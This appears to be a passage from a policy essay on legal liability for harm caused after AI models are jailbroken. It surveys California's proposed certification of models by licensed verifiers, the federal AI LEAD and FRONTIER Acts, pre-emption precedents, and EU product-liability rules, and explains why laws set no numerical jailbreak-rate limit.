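Some proposals would go further and protect developers from lawsuits if they meet an approved standard. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but the bill as introduced would have given the developer of a certified model a defense to suits over personal injury or property damage. It does not appear to have become law. Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted the idea, calls these organizations independent verifiers. In its plan, the government would choose the outcomes it wanted and the verifiers would design tests for them. Courts would presume that a verified developer had taken proper care, though a plaintiff could try to rebut this.

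This approach appeals because specialists would set the standard before an injury, instead of a jury setting it afterwards. A verifier could specify the topic, attacker and number of tries, and update the test every few months, which no legislature could do. Smaller companies would know what was expected of them. Certification that required thorough testing would also reduce developers' incentive to avoid looking for problems.

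The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Strict verifiers would lose customers to lenient ones, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for generous credit ratings. The state could revoke a bad verifier's license, but it would need expertise to recognize one, and the plan exists partly because the state lacks it.

A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Suppose a verifier certifies a model in January, and in March an engineer finds that a $1 million filter would prevent $4 million of expected harm. Ordinary negligence law gives the developer a strong reason to buy the filter. If certification is a complete defense, that reason disappears until the next review. A rebuttable presumption is much better, because plaintiffs could show that the developer knew about the filter and chose not to buy it. But even a presumption would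 make cases harder for plaintiffs who can't afford much investigation and who had no say in choosing the verifier.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress has considered both more liability and less state regulation. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. It would classify these systems as products, which would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. Injured people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. States could keep stronger protections. The bill does not specify a jailbreak rate and does not appear to have passed.

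Other proposals would override, or pre-empt, state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress can override state law, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have done so for three years.

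Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a risk-based national framework. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the bill's pre-emption of state law after seven weeks of feedback. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

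For someone injured after a jailbreak, the wording of any federal pre-emption clause could matter more than the fate of SB 53, because the clause might also bar ordinary negligence claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal statute barring different state "requirements" for medical devices also barred negligence suits over devices that regulators had approved. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard, partly because the statute there barred only a state "law or regulation" and separately preserved common-law liability. If a federal law barred negligence claims without setting its own standard, injured people would be worse off than if no legislature had acted.

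### The European rules

The European Union has separate laws for regulating AI models and for compensating injured people. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attackers, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules.

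The code addresses jailbreaks more directly than the American state laws do. It requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure and lists jailbreaking as an example. But each developer defines the levels of risk it will accept and has to justify them to the Commission, so the code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". A regulator that reads several competing companies' justifications can at least notice when one accepts far more risk than the others.

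The AI Act does not give injured people a right to damages. They may be able to use the new Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to write the directive into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, and liability does not depend on carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

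Several of its rules favor plaintiffs in a jailbreak case. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The presumption based on a malfunction is close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American law. A criminal's role in causing the harm doesn't reduce the damages the developer owes, although a court may reduce them if the victim was also at fault.

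The developer has a state-of-the-art defense only if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Matching the best competitor or showing that the defect would have been expensive to fix is not enough. The relevant knowledge includes anything discovered while the developer still controls the product, which for a hosted model means until it is withdrawn. Member states can keep existing rules that deny developers this defense, but new ones must be limited to specific categories of products, justified by the public interest and proportionate.

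As with foreseeability in negligence, the result may depend on whether the court considers one ingenious method or the model's general weakness against jailbreaks, which the industry has known about for years. Even if the court considers the general weakness, the plaintiff would still have to show that this model was worse than people could reasonably expect, because every tested model has this weakness and the public isn't entitled to expect perfect safety. Jailbreak rates and expert hours would be useful evidence of that, even though the directive sets no limit for either.

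### Why legislators have avoided a number

None of these laws and proposals sets a maximum jailbreak rate, although several contain exact figures for things that are easy to count, such as 10²⁶ operations, 50 victims and 72 hours. A legislature that wrote "below 1%" into a statute would also have to choose the test, and developers would then train their models to pass it. The figure could stay in the statute for years after attackers had moved on to other methods.

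Governments set numerical limits for dangers that are difficult to measure, such as contaminants in drinking water, but they usually let an agency set and revise both the limit and the test. New York's new office can make rules under the RAISE Act, but a rule requiring a particular jailbreak rate might exceed its powers because the act is mainly about disclosure. For now, a number with legal force is most likely to come from the companies. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with any maximum rate it publishes in its framework, though no law requires it to publish one.
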